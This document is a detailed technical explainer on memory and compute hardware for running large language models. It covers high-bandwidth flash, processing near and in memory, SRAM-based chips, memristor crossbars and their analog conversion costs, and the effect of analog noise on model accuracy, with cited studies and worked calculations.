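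The benefit depended on the model. For GLM-5.2, whose sparse attention reads only selected parts of the cache, adding flash to 16 GPUs halved the time needed to complete a set of agent sessions. When the sessions were five times as long, adding flash cut the time by 84.5% and energy use by 62.4%. But users waited longer for each token (about 220 milliseconds instead of 161 in the shorter sessions). For Qwen3-32B, which reads its whole cache at every step, adding flash cut completion time by 21% but raised energy use by 16%. Yu and colleagues assume that reading a bit from HBF takes twice as much energy as reading it from HBM.

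Yu's team found that cutting HBF's bandwidth to a quarter slowed GLM-5.2 by only 1–2%, although Son and colleagues had found full bandwidth essential. The results differ because Yu's team kept all the HBM, which still handled the most frequent reads. In Son's systems, the flash had to handle most of those reads.

Replacing some of a GPU's HBM with flash can slow down a server. Li and colleagues simulated servers that stored old KV caches on ordinary solid-state drives, then replaced the drives with HBF. The HBF took up space in the GPU package, which halved the capacity and bandwidth of the HBM. Requests took 2 to 5.5 times as long, even though the HBF was faster than the drives.

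To find out how much the flash mattered, they made it 3.75 times as fast. If a fraction f of the total time goes to waiting for flash, making the flash k times as fast saves:

fraction of time saved = f × (1 − 1/k)

The requests finished only 0.75% sooner in one of the two HBF designs, so f was about 1%. Even instantaneous flash could not have made up for the lost HBM. In all four production workloads tested, the server also wrote more data to flash than it read back, because the most reusable caches stayed in the faster memory. These results count against replacing drives with HBF under unchanged software, but not against using it for weights or widely shared text.

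### When HBF might arrive

Sandisk announced in August 2026 that it had taped out its first HBF die, meaning that it had finished the design and sent it for manufacturing. According to Sandisk's *Scaling the Memory Wall*, the company had planned to deliver the first samples in the second half of 2026. On an October 30 earnings call, it said it expected to deliver them in 2027, 赵 reported in *闪迪电话会*. Analysts expect mass production in 2028, according to notes cited in TrendForce's *Sandisk Reportedly Tapes Out First HBF Product* (2026).

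Some HBF will be slower than the more optimistic simulations assume. The first industry specification, published in August, defines three grades from about 0.4 to 3.0 TB/s per stack, according to TechRadar's *SK Hynix and SanDisk reveal first specs for High Bandwidth Flash*. The slowest grade is close to the 0.35 TB/s at which most of the flash went unused in Son's simulations.

Sandisk says that one GPU with HBF can run a model that needs eight GPUs with HBM, and that four such GPUs can match the output of those eight. Only the second claim is about speed, and it implies a twofold gain in throughput per GPU. StorageReview points out that these are a vendor's figures for unreleased chips, shown on a chart without a scale.

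The economic case for HBF could still be strong. Sandisk's chief executive said DRAM costs 20 to 40 times as much as one-bit-per-cell flash. HBF would also reduce demand for scarce HBM, but if production starts in 2028, it will be too late for the year when SK hynix expects the shortage to be worst.

### Logic under the memory

Another approach keeps the DRAM and moves some of the arithmetic closer to it. The base die at the bottom of every HBM stack passes data between the DRAM above it and the GPU beside it. Designers can add arithmetic units to this die, so that weights or caches travel down the stack and only the much smaller results cross the package to the GPU.

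The connections between the base die and the DRAM stay the same, so bandwidth doesn't increase. Ma and Patterson estimate that the shorter path cuts power by a factor of 2 to 3. If that applied to the full 40 W of an HBM4 stack, a GPU with eight stacks would save about 160 to 210 W. The GPU's own arithmetic and on-chip memory would still use as much energy as before.

Li and colleagues also simulated a base-die unit that handled attention for DeepSeek-V3.2 on eight H100s. It cut the time spent on attention during decode by 43%, but typical decode time changed by only about 0.4%. The experts' calculations and communication between GPUs took as long as before. A base-die unit would have to handle the weights as well as the caches to make a large difference to a model like this.

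Custom 3D stacking can also increase bandwidth. Today's GPUs connect to HBM along the edges of the chip, so the length of those edges limits the number of connections. Placing memory directly above or below the logic allows connections across the chip's whole area. Doubling the length of a chip's sides doubles the total edge length but quadruples the area. Ma and Patterson expect near-memory designs, including custom 3D stacking, to deliver 2 to 5 times the usual bandwidth per watt.

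Heat is the main obstacle, because a stack has less surface area for cooling than the same chips laid side by side. To limit it, designers can run the logic at a lower clock speed and voltage. This suits decode, which needs little arithmetic per byte, but such a chip would be poor at prefill and training. The examples Ma and Patterson cite are research proposals and a concept that AMD presented in 2023. They think the industry may first need a standard for connecting memory and logic made by different companies.

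### Processors on the memory die

Designers can go further by placing small processors inside the DRAM chips. A DRAM die has many banks, which normally share a limited number of connections to the outside. A processor beside each bank can read from that bank directly, and all the processors can work at once. Samsung presented a version of HBM with such processors, HBM-PIM, in 2021. SK hynix followed in 2022 with AiM, which uses the graphics memory GDDR6. Both are working chips, so this approach is more mature than HBF or custom 3D stacking.

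Ma and Patterson acknowledge that processors on the memory die have higher bandwidth and use less energy to move data, but they prefer separate dies for data centers, for the reasons in the table.

| | Processors on the memory die | Logic on a separate die |
|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth per watt, relative to standard memory | 5–10 times | 2–5 times |
| Data available to each processor | 32–64 MB | 16–32 GB |
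| Quality of the logic | Slower and less efficient in a DRAM process | Better, because it uses a process made for logic |
| Memory density | Lower, because logic takes up space | Unchanged |
| Memory supply | Low volumes and fewer suppliers | Ordinary commodity memory |

The second row describes the biggest problem for programmers. A trillion-parameter model at 4 bits has 500 GB of weights, which programmers would have to split into at least 7,800 pieces to fit into 64 MB banks. With logic on separate dies, 16 to 32 pieces would be enough. Each processor works efficiently only on data in its own bank, so the system has to distribute inputs to thousands of processors and combine their partial results after every layer. Ma and Patterson say their experience with language models in data centers supports this.

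Batching further weakens the case for processing in memory. A GPU serving a batch of 300 requests reads each weight once and uses it 300 times. Processors in the memory would have to do all 300 multiplications on a die that can't get rid of much heat. The case is stronger for attention, where batching doesn't reduce the reads. Phones are another plausible use, since they run smaller models for one user at a time.

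In-memory computing researchers report far larger gains. *End-to-End Transformer Acceleration Through Processing-in-Memory Architectures* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a digital design that multiplies inputs by weights inside its memory blocks. When running OPT-6.7B, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, the design achieved 159.9 times the energy efficiency and 49.6 times the throughput of NVIDIA's A100 GPU.

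Part of that gain comes from compressing the KV cache. The design removes the less important values and stores the rest in fewer bits, so less data moves to and from external memory. A GPU could also use a compressed cache, though Yang and colleagues argue that compressing it efficiently as the model runs requires dedicated circuits. The A100 also dates from 2020. The result is a good reason to keep studying in-memory hardware for small models, but a trillion-parameter model is about 150 times as large as OPT-6.7B, and the result doesn't address Ma and Patterson's objection about splitting a very large model into thousands of pieces.

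### Weights in on-chip SRAM

Some companies store all weights in SRAM on the processor chip instead of in DRAM. NVIDIA's Groq 3 chip reads its SRAM at 150 TB/s, nearly seven times the memory bandwidth of a Rubin GPU, but it has only 1/576 of the GPU's memory capacity.

Ma and Patterson argue that SRAM alone is not enough. Cerebras and Groq designed their first chips about a decade ago, before language models outgrew on-chip memory, and both later had to add external DRAM. The table shows how much hardware it would take to hold a trillion 4-bit weights, excluding KV caches, based on the makers' specifications.

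| Design | SRAM per unit | Units needed for 500 GB |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras WSE-3, a processor the size of a whole silicon wafer | 44 GB | 12 wafers |
| d-Matrix Corsair, a card with arithmetic built into its SRAM | 2 GB | 250 cards |
| Groq 3 | 0.5 GB | 1,000 chips |
| IBM NorthPole, a research chip | 0.224 GB | 2,233 chips |

KV caches could easily need more chips than the weights. At Kimi K2.6's 0.03 MB per token, the cache for a coding session with 100,000 tokens takes up 3 GB, which fills six Groq chips. A thousand such sessions would need 6,000 chips, six times as many as the model's weights. NVIDIA puts 256 Groq 3 chips in a rack called LPX, with 128 GB of SRAM in total, and intends it to work alongside Rubin GPUs, which have much more room for caches. d-Matrix includes slower DRAM on its cards for the same reason.

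A rough calculation shows what users would gain in speed. Suppose that a dense model with a trillion weights has 60 layers, and that about 16 Groq chips hold each layer. The layers run one after another, and each group of chips reads its weights in 3.3 microseconds. With Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figures of 9 microseconds per matrix multiplication and two multiplications per layer, one token takes:

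reading the weights: 60 × 3.3 microseconds ≈ 0.2 milliseconds

multiplication and communication delays: 60 × 2 × 9 microseconds ≈ 1.1 milliseconds

At 1.3 milliseconds per token, one user gets about 780 tokens a second. Two Rubin GPUs would need about 11 milliseconds just to read the weights, which limits them to about 88 tokens a second. In this example, SRAM makes reading the weights more than 50 times as fast, but the user's text arrives only about nine times as fast. The 9-microsecond delay was an assumption about GPU clusters, and a network designed for low latency could shorten it. Ma and Patterson list low-latency networks as a research priority because latency matters more than bandwidth when chips exchange many small messages.

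Published measurements also show a speed gain far smaller than the difference in memory bandwidth. A Cerebras wafer reads its SRAM at 21,000 TB/s, over 300 times the combined memory bandwidth of eight B200 GPUs. In May 2025, Artificial Analysis measured about 2,500 tokens a second per user for Llama 4 Maverick on Cerebras hardware, compared with about 1,000 on eight B200s.

IBM reported in 2024 that 16 NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter model in under a millisecond per token. Each card held fewer than 200 million parameters, and at that density a trillion-parameter model would need more than 5,000 cards.

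### Weights fixed in wiring

The Canadian company Taalas has gone furthest by building a model's weights into the chip. A fixed weight can be part of the wiring pattern, so it does not need the circuits that ordinary memory uses to change stored values. This saves space and puts each weight beside the circuit that uses it. The chip still needs some SRAM for KV caches and small adjustments to the model.

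In February 2026, Taalas reported that its first chip, HC1, ran Llama 3.1 8B at about 17,000 tokens a second for one user. The chip stores the weights in a mix of 3-bit and 6-bit formats, which the company acknowledged reduced answer quality somewhat. This is the fastest result described here, but the model is small and was already a year and a half old.

At 8 billion weights per chip, a model with a trillion weights would need 125 chips. That is an eighth of the number of Groq chips required, but an operator would have to replace all 125 to switch to a new model. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in two months by changing only two wiring layers. The approach makes most sense for a model that will be in heavy demand for a year or more without a better one replacing it.

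## How does a memristor array multiply a matrix by a vector?

A memristor array stores a matrix of weights as electrical conductances. When a circuit applies a vector's values as voltages, the currents that flow out of the array represent the product. The multiplication takes one step and very little energy, but converting the currents back into digital numbers often takes more energy than the multiplication.

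### The missing circuit element

The circuit theorist Leon Chua proposed the memristor in 1971 because of a gap in circuit theory. The theory uses four quantities: voltage v, current i, charge q (current added up over time) and flux φ (voltage added up over time). A resistor relates voltage to current, a capacitor relates charge to voltage, and an inductor relates flux to current. No known component related flux to charge, so Chua proposed one:

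dφ = M(q) dq

Dividing both sides by a short interval of time gives v = M(q) × i. M is therefore a resistance that depends on how much charge has passed through the device. If M is constant, the device is an ordinary resistor.

In 2008, Strukov, Snider and colleagues, in *The missing memristor found*, described such a device from Hewlett-Packard's laboratories. It was a 5-nanometre film of titanium dioxide between two platinum contacts, and part of the film lacked some of its oxygen. The missing atoms leave positively charged vacancies, which make the oxide conduct. Current moves the vacancies and so shifts the boundary between the conducting and insulating parts. The team derived this approximate formula:

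M(q) = R_off × (1 − μ × R_on × q / D²)

R_off is the resistance of a film without vacancies, R_on is its resistance when vacancies fill it, μ is how easily the vacancies move, and D is the film's thickness. The effect of a given charge is proportional to 1/D², so it is a million times as large in a film one nanometre thick as in one a micrometre thick. The team claimed ideal behaviour only within a limited range, since the boundary can't move beyond the edge of the film.

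Critics soon disputed that this was the element Chua had described. Vongehr and Meng (2015), in *The Missing Memristor has Not been Found*, point out that researchers had known about such films since the 1960s. They argue that Chua's hypothetical device needed magnetic flux, as an inductor does, whereas Hewlett-Packard's would work in a world without magnetism. Isaac Abraham (2018), an engineer at Intel, goes further in *The case for rejecting the memristor as a fundamental circuit element*, arguing that neither the 1971 concept nor the 2008 device is fundamental.

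Pershin and Di Ventra (2018), in *A simple test for ideal memristors*, proposed an experiment that can settle part of the dispute. The experimenter connects a device in series with a capacitor, applies a voltage pulse and lets the capacitor discharge. The same amount of charge flows through the device in each direction, so an ideal memristor must return to its original resistance. Kim, Pershin and colleagues (2019), in *An experimental proof that resistance-switching memory cells are not memristors*, ran the test more than 60 times. A device made of copper and silicon dioxide failed, going from 53 to 19.5 kilohms after a 1-volt pulse, and so did two commercial types. All the tested devices belonged to one family, in which metal ions move through the material. For oxide devices like Hewlett-Packard's, the team relied on a mathematical model that Hewlett-Packard's own researchers had developed.

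Chua has since defined memristors much more broadly. In *Everything You Wish to Know About Memristors But Are Afraid to Ask*, Chua (2015) counts any two-terminal device as a memristor if its current-voltage curve forms a loop that always passes through zero when the input alternates. The ideal memristor of 1971 is the narrowest of his four classes. Mouttet (2012), in *Memresistors and non-memristive zero-crossing hysteresis curves*, objects that Chua's original paper mentioned a forerunner of phase-change memory but still held that nobody had found a memristor. That device counts as a memristor under the wider definition.

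The disagreement continues. *Analysis and Applications of Neuromorphic Memristors in Artificial Intelligence Computing*, an August 2026 review, still credits Hewlett-Packard with confirming Chua's prediction. A 2019 paper called "Real memristor found" was retracted, and *An experimental demonstration of the memristor test* (2021) lists the retraction among its references.

None of this affects whether the devices are useful for computing. An ideal memristor would be awkward to use as memory, because any net charge from reading it would change the stored value. Real devices fail the test because they hardly change below a threshold voltage, but that threshold also lets a circuit read them at a low voltage and program them at a higher one.

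### Multiplication in a crossbar

In resistive RAM, one voltage pulse grows a thin conducting filament through an insulating layer, and a pulse of the opposite polarity breaks it. Stopping partway leaves an intermediate conductance, as Trejo Pizzo (2025) explains in the design proposal *Multi-Level Resistive Synapses for On-Chip Neural Networks*. Conductance is the inverse of resistance and is measured in siemens (S).

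A crossbar has a device at every crossing of a row wire and a column wire. Most designs add a transistor at each crossing, which lets the circuit program one device at a time and blocks stray currents. To multiply, the circuit applies each input as a voltage on one row and holds the columns at zero volts. By Ohm's law, each device passes a current equal to its conductance times the voltage on its row. By Kirchhoff's current law, the currents flowing into a column add up. The total for column j is

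I_j = Σ_i G_ij V_i

where V_i is the voltage on row i and G_ij is the conductance where row i meets column j. The table works through an array with two rows and two columns, with conductances in microsiemens (µS) and currents in microamperes (µA).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1, at 0.1 V | 10 µS × 0.1 V = 1 µA | 20 µS × 0.1 V = 2 µA |
| Row 2, at 0.2 V | 30 µS × 0.2 V = 6 µA | 40 µS × 0.2 V = 8 µA |
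| Total current | 7 µA | 10 µA |

The four devices together use 3.1 microwatts. If the voltages last 10 nanoseconds, the devices use 0.031 picojoules, or about 0.008 per multiplication. Dally's figure for a digital multiplication and addition in an older process was 1.5 picojoules, nearly 200 times as much. This comparison overstates the crossbar's advantage, because the digital result is more precise and the analog figure leaves out all the circuits around the array.

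A larger crossbar takes no more steps than a smaller one. One with 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications at once. But Wolters and colleagues note that inputs needing the same weights have to go through the array one at a time. Because a crossbar never moves its weights, batching doesn't save energy as it does on a GPU, so the crossbar's advantage over a GPU should be greatest when batches are small.

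### Signed weights, longer numbers and larger matrices

About half of a neural network's weights are negative, but a conductance can't be negative. Designers therefore use two devices for each weight and subtract one device's current from the other's. If the two columns in the example were paired this way, they would represent weights of 10 − 20 = −10 µS and 30 − 40 = −10 µS, and the output would be 7 − 10 = −3 µA.

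A circuit can represent an input by the size of a voltage, which requires a digital-to-analog converter on each row. It can also keep the voltage fixed and vary the length of the pulse, while a capacitor on each column collects the charge. Or it can send the input one bit at a time. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so for a weight of 6 the array produces 6, then 0, then 6. Digital logic multiplies these by 4, 2 and 1 and adds the results to get 30.

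Bit slicing does the same for weights. Single resistive devices have stored up to 8 bits, but Wolters and colleagues report that large arrays often fall short of this because of noise and drift. An 8-bit weight can instead occupy four devices of 2 bits each. The weight 182, for instance, becomes the slices 2, 3, 1 and 2:

2 × 64 + 3 × 16 + 1 × 4 + 2 × 1 = 182

Each slice has its own column, and digital logic combines the results. With a second set of devices for the sign, one 8-bit weight takes eight devices.

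Wire resistance limits the size of an array, because the voltage drops along the wires when large currents flow. Designers therefore cut large matrices into tiles. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix fills 16 × 16 = 256 arrays of 256 × 256 devices if each weight uses one device, or 2,048 arrays if each weight uses eight. Sixteen tiles contribute to each output, and digital circuits usually add their partial sums.

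### Why the converters are expensive

An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) measures a column's output and rounds it to the nearest of a fixed set of levels. With b bits it has 2^b levels, and Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *ROMER*, give the spacing between them as

step = V_ref / (2^b − 1)

where V_ref is the range of voltages that the converter covers. If the range is 1 volt, the steps are 67 millivolts apart at 4 bits, 3.9 at 8 bits and 1 at 10 bits.

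The fastest kind of converter compares its input with every boundary between levels at once, which takes 15 comparators for 4 bits, 255 for 8 bits and 1,023 for 10 bits. Other kinds reuse one comparator and take longer, but they still have to keep electrical noise below the size of a step. Each additional bit halves the step, and when noise from heat is the limit, halving the noise takes about four times the energy per conversion.

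The precision needed depends on how much the array adds up. With 256 rows and 8-bit inputs and weights, a column's sum can reach

256 × 255 × 255 ≈ 16.6 million

and recording it exactly takes 24 bits, which is impractical. With 2-bit slices and inputs sent one bit at a time, the largest sum is 256 × 3 = 768, which fits in 10 bits. But the array must now convert four slices for each of eight input bits, or 32 conversions for one output. That is one conversion for every eight multiplications. The 4,096 × 4,096 matrix would need about 2.1 million conversions for a single token, even if each pair of devices shares a converter.

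Converters therefore account for much of the power and area. Wolters and colleagues cite one measurement for resistive RAM designs in which ADCs used up to 50% of the power and 30% of the area, and another in which they used up to 58% of the energy and 81% of the area. At 58%, eliminating all other energy use would cut the total by only 42%, a factor of 1.7.

Designers can reduce this overhead in several ways, each with a drawback. One is to share a converter among columns. *Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* (2026) uses one 4-bit ADC for every eight columns, which saves area but means the columns must be read in turn. Another is to use lower-precision converters, which is sensible because noise makes the last bits of an analog sum meaningless anyway. *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) concludes that 4 to 8 bits are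 enough for arrays that solve matrix equations. But those solvers can repeat a calculation to correct its errors, whereas a language model passes each result straight to the next step. Developers can partly compensate by training the model to tolerate low-precision converters.

The most radical solution is to keep signals analog from layer to layer and digitize only the final output. Ulmann and colleagues describe this as the ideal and call the present obstacle the "ADC wall". Errors would build up through an all-analog network, so its signals would have to be far more robust than they are now.

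### A transformer layer on the hardware

Crossbars suit the parts of a language model that multiply by fixed weights. The table follows one token through a standard transformer layer.

| Step | Calculation | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Normalize the token's vector | Rescaling | Digital circuits |
| Compute its query, key and value | Multiplication by fixed weights | Crossbars |
| Compare the query with all earlier keys | Multiplication by the KV cache | Usually digital circuits |
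| Turn the scores into proportions (softmax) | Exponentials and division | Digital circuits |
| Combine the earlier values in those proportions | Multiplication by the KV cache | Usually digital circuits |
| Project the result | Multiplication by fixed weights | Crossbars |
| Add it to the original vector and normalize | Addition and rescaling | Digital circuits |
| First feed-forward matrix | Multiplication by fixed weights | Crossbars |
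| Activation function | Nonlinear function of each value | Digital circuits |
| Second feed-forward matrix | Multiplication by fixed weights | Crossbars |

Data cross between analog and digital form several times in each layer. Wolters and colleagues cite one count in which nonlinear steps make up as much as 27% of the operations in models like GPT-3. In resistive RAM designs, these steps and the conversions they require can use up to 70% of the system's energy.

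Attention is harder to map onto memristor arrays because the keys and values change with every token. Zhou and colleagues model a system that writes the KV cache into analog arrays, so that the arrays can do attention's multiplications too. Frequent writing could wear out the arrays. Suppose a cache for 8,000 tokens fills at 100 tokens a second and the next conversation overwrites it. Each device is then written once every 80 seconds. If it can survive 100,000 writes, the figure Wolters and colleagues list for resistive RAM, it would last about three months, or less if long inputs filled the cache faster. More durable devices would last for years.

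The share of the work that crossbars can do therefore depends on the length of the text. A standard layer of width d has about 12d² weights, which take 24d² FLOP per token. Attention to n earlier tokens takes about 4nd FLOP. The ratio of the second to the first is

4nd / 24d² = n / 6d

GPT-3 has a width of 12,288, so with 2,048 tokens of text the ratio is about 3%, and nearly all the arithmetic uses fixed weights. At 128,000 tokens, a model of that width would do 1.7 times as much arithmetic on the cache as on the weights. Many newer models use forms of attention that need less arithmetic, so the crossbars would do a larger share of the total.

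Mixtures of experts partly suit crossbars. Zhou and colleagues point out that the experts stay in place, so the hardware doesn't have to fetch them, and that idle experts use no energy. But the operator still has to buy arrays for every expert, and in Kimi K3, over 96% of the weights would be idle while the model processed a single token.

### Which memory device?

Several kinds of memory can serve as the adjustable conductances in an array. Phase-change memory uses heat to switch a material between a crystalline state, which conducts well, and a disordered one, which does not. Magnetic RAM (MRAM) has two magnetic layers, and its resistance depends on whether they are magnetized in the same direction. A ferroelectric transistor (FeFET) has a layer whose electrical polarization controls how well the transistor conducts. Flash memory uses trapped charge to control conduction, but *Neuromorphic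 Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that it is slow to program and needs high voltages.

The next table gives ranges from Wolters and colleagues, *The Landscape of Compute-near-memory and Compute-in-memory* (2024), *HOPE* (2024) and *3D MPSoC with On-Chip Cache Support* (2025). The flash endurance figure is for cells that store one bit. F is the size of the smallest feature that a manufacturing process can make, so cell areas in F² are comparable across processes.

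| Device | Levels per cell | Write energy per bit | Writes before wear-out | Cell area | Memristor in Chua's broad sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistive RAM | Up to 256 in single devices | 0.1–1 pJ | 10⁵–10⁸ | 4–16 F² | Yes |
| Phase-change memory | Several | 18–100 pJ | 10⁵–10⁸ | 4–16 F² | Yes |
| FeFET | Several | 0.001–1 pJ | 10¹⁰–10¹⁵ | 4–16 F² | No, it has three terminals |
| MRAM | 2 | 0.1–2.5 pJ | 10¹⁵ | 6–80 F² | Yes, in its two-terminal form |
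| Flash | 2–16 | 0.1–1 pJ | 10⁵ | 4–6 F² | No, it is a transistor |

None of the five has been shown to be a memristor in the strict sense defined in 1971. *HOPE* lists a retention of 10 years for all of them. *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory* (2026) gives similar figures, except for resistive RAM with metal filaments, which loses its data sooner. These figures are for digital storage, and an analog weight can become inaccurate long before a stored bit is lost.

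The ranges are wide because the sources disagree. Wolters and colleagues give the write energy of resistive RAM as 2 nanojoules, at least 2,000 times the figure in the table. Endurance also varies with the material, and Trejo Pizzo lists up to 10¹² writes for tantalum oxide.

Write energy and endurance matter little for a model's fixed weights. A trillion 4-bit weights, each split into two slices with a positive and a negative device per slice, would take four trillion devices. Even at 2 nanojoules per device, programming them all once would use only 8,000 joules, or about 2 watt-hours. An operator who replaced the model every week would take almost 2,000 years to reach 100,000 writes. Both properties become important when the stored values change constantly, as they do in a KV cache or during training.

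The number of levels and the density matter more for fixed weights. MRAM does poorly on both. Its high resistance is only two or three times its low one, which leaves no room for reliable levels in between. Resistive RAM looks much better, since Wolters and colleagues give its cell a tenth of the area of an SRAM cell, but the surrounding circuits cancel most of that advantage. *Probabilistic Memory for Trustworthy Edge Intelligence* found that in a 32-kilobyte array, including converters, resistive RAM needed only 40% less area per bit than SRAM, and a ferroelectric memory needed 54% less. Both took about 2.3 times as long as SRAM and saved at most 19% of the energy.

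According to *A Comparative Study of Digital Memristor-Based Processing-In-Memory*, separate memristor memory chips still cost more to make than flash or DRAM. But memristors built into a processor chip reportedly cost a third to a quarter as much to make as other embedded non-volatile memory, such as flash.

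## What errors do analog arrays make, and can language models tolerate them?

Every weight in an analog array is slightly wrong, and a language model passes the resulting errors from layer to layer. In simulations, unmodified models can lose much of their accuracy, and the losses are greatest in small models and long calculations. Training or calibration can bring some larger models to within a few points of their digital scores. Most of this evidence comes from simulations, and a test on a real chip used a model with only 7.1 million weights.

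### Six sources of error

| Source | Cause | Effect on a column's output |
|---|---|---|
| Programming error | A device settles near its target conductance, not exactly on it | The same error on every use |
| Read noise | Conductance fluctuates from moment to moment | A different error on every use |
| Drift | Conductance changes after programming | An error that grows with time |
| Voltage drop | Wires have resistance | Distant devices contribute too little, especially when currents are large |
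| Stuck devices | A defect holds a device at high or low resistance | One weight is badly wrong |
| Converter quantization | Converters have few levels and a limited range | Small differences disappear and large values are cut off |

The two-by-two crossbar example shows the size of some of these effects. Column 1 had devices of 10 and 30 µS on rows at 0.1 and 0.2 V, and produced 7 µA. If programming leaves the second device at 31 µS, the column produces 7.2 µA. If wire resistance cuts that device's voltage to 0.19 V, the column produces 6.7 µA. If a defect holds the second device at 1 µS, the output falls to 1.2 µA.

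After each pulse, the circuit reads the device and adjusts it again until it is close to the target, but some programming error remains. This error is the largest source of noise in a 64-core phase-change chip from IBM, according to *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025). Devices with high conductance have larger errors, though these errors are smaller relative to the values stored.

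Drift is most pronounced in phase-change memory, where conductance falls after programming. Engineers usually model it as a power law:

G(t) = G₀ × (t/t₀)^−ν

G₀ is the conductance at time t₀, and ν describes how fast the device drifts. If ν is 0.05, each tenfold increase in time cuts the conductance by 11%, so a device loses the same fraction between 1 and 10 seconds as between 1 and 10 days. The chip can correct for drift by multiplying the outputs by one number, but this removes only part of the error because devices drift at different rates.

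Converters often share one range across a whole array, which forces a compromise between small rounding errors and covering the largest outputs. Suppose a column's output is typically around 64 units but occasionally reaches 640. A 6-bit converter covering −640 to 640 has steps of about 20 units, and the typical rounding error is about 6 units, or 9% of a typical output. Narrowing the range to ±256 cuts the rounding error to under 4%, but the converter then records an output of 640 as 256.

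### How weight errors add up

A long sum doesn't average these errors away. Suppose that a column adds n products, every input is 1, and the weights have random signs and a typical (root-mean-square) size of 1. Positive and negative weights partly cancel, so the total is typically around √n. If each weight also has an independent error of typical size s, the variances add:

variance of the total error = n × s²

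typical error in the total = s × √n

The table uses s = 0.08, an error of 8% in a typical weight.

| Products in the sum | Typical total | Typical error, if errors are independent | Error, if every weight is 0.08 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| 256 | 16 | 1.3 | 20 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 5.1 | 328 |

Independent errors stay at 8% of the typical total, however long the sum is. A shared error is five times the typical total when the sum has 4,096 products. It can arise when a circuit subtracts the wrong reference conductance from every device. Engineers can measure a shared error once and subtract it, but they can't correct independent errors this way because those differ from weight to weight.

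Programming errors also stay the same from one token to the next, so a model that writes a thousand tokens of reasoning computes every one with the same wrong weights. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next.

### What noise does to reasoning

Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?*, simulated resistive RAM running the 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3. They divided its weight matrices into 64 × 64 blocks and added random errors with a standard deviation of σ times the largest weight in the block. If the weights follow a bell curve, the largest of a block's 4,096 weights is nearly four times a typical one. A σ of 0.02 therefore means an error of nearly 8% in a typical weight, about the same as in the table above.

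The next table shows their results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. In the noisy rows, 1% of devices are also stuck.

| Hardware | IFEval | MATH-500 | Energy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU | 57.1% | 51.5% | 1.43 J |
| Memristors, σ = 0.005 | 56.8% | 49.6% | 0.04 J |
| Memristors, σ = 0.01 | 53.6% | 40.5% | 0.06 J |
| Memristors, σ = 0.015 | 49.1% | 27.3% | 0.33 J |
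| Memristors, σ = 0.02 | 39.8% | 11.4% | 2.63 J |

At the highest noise level, the memristor system used more energy than the GPU because the model produced very long, repetitive answers. At σ = 0.02, 52% of the mistakes that noise introduced were failures to give any final answer, compared with 5% at σ = 0.005. Letting the model reason at length before answering helped up to σ = 0.01, but the benefit quickly disappeared with more noise.

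Stuck devices alone did little damage, lowering the MATH-500 score by only a point at a typical rate of 0.5%. But Wu and colleagues simulated these faults by flipping bits in the fractional part of each 16-bit weight, which can't change a weight by a factor of two or more. A real stuck device could turn a weight near zero into one of the largest in the array, so the simulation may understate the damage.

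Wu and colleagues also tested redundancy, which stores several copies of each weight and averages their outputs. Averaging four copies halves independent errors. At σ = 0.02, making four copies of the feed-forward matrices raised the MATH-500 score from 11.4% to 30.1% and the chip area from 75 to 193 mm². Making four copies of the attention matrices instead raised the score to 25.1% and the area to 160 mm². The two options gave almost the same improvement per square millimetre added. Energy use fell in both cases because the answers became shorter.

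Rahman and Qian found in *Attention Under Attack* that the matrices that compute queries, keys and values are the most sensitive to analog noise. This result is compatible with the larger gain from copying the feed-forward matrices, since those matrices contain more weights.

### Expert routing and the KV cache

In mixtures of experts, noise can also make the router, a small network that scores the experts for each token, choose the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues simulated this with a noise model fitted to measurements from a real chip. In OLMoE, a model with 7 billion parameters, noise nearly doubled the variance of the router's scores. A few experts received far too many tokens, while others were hardly used.

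Their remedy, ROMER, overwrites the least-used experts with second copies of the busiest ones and narrows the spread of the router's scores. It needs no retraining, but the overwritten experts are lost, and replacing too many made the results worse than doing nothing. In their hardware simulations, ROMER increased response time by an average of 7.8% and power by 7.4%.

Zhou and colleagues measured the benefit in perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. Lower is better. On a collection of Wikipedia articles, the noise expected at 80 °C raised OLMoE's perplexity from 10.48 to 13.13, and ROMER brought it down to 11.43, a 13% reduction. The paper's headline reduction of almost 60% comes from another test, in which the unprotected model did much worse.

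The repaired model's loss was still about 0.09 higher than without noise (ln(11.43/10.48) = 0.087). By the Chinchilla formula, training with ten times Chinchilla's compute would lower the loss by only 0.05. The two figures come from different models and texts, but they show that a noise penalty that looks small can cancel the benefit of a much larger training run.

Storing the KV cache in analog arrays exposes it to noise too. Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Selective KV Cache Protection*, simulated this for nine models, using error measurements from hundreds of chips. Average perplexity rose from 11.06 to 33.91. Most of that increase came from two small models, and Llama 3.2 1B's perplexity rose from 15.42 to 100.78. Perplexity changed much less for several larger models.

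Errors in the first tokens and the most recent ones did the most harm. Language models tend to attend heavily to the first token even when it carries no useful meaning, so an error there affects every later token. Recent tokens matter because they contain the local context. Feng and colleagues kept the first 8 and the latest 120 tokens in digital memory and left the rest in analog arrays, which reduced average perplexity to 11.95. In a simulation at 100 °C, decoding used 3% more energy and took 4% longer than with an unprotected analog cache. These figures are design estimates, because the team has not built the complete system.

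### A test on a real chip

IBM has run ALBERT, a small transformer, on an analog chip (Chen, Ambrogio and colleagues, 2025, *Demonstration of transformer-based ALBERT model on a 14nm analog AI inference chip*). The chip stored the model's 7.1 million analog weights in 28.3 million phase-change devices, four per weight. Its average accuracy over seven language-understanding tasks was 1.8% below the digital model's. Training the model for the hardware had raised accuracy by 4.4%. Drift lowered accuracy by about 5% over 30 days, and recalibration cut that loss to less than 1%.

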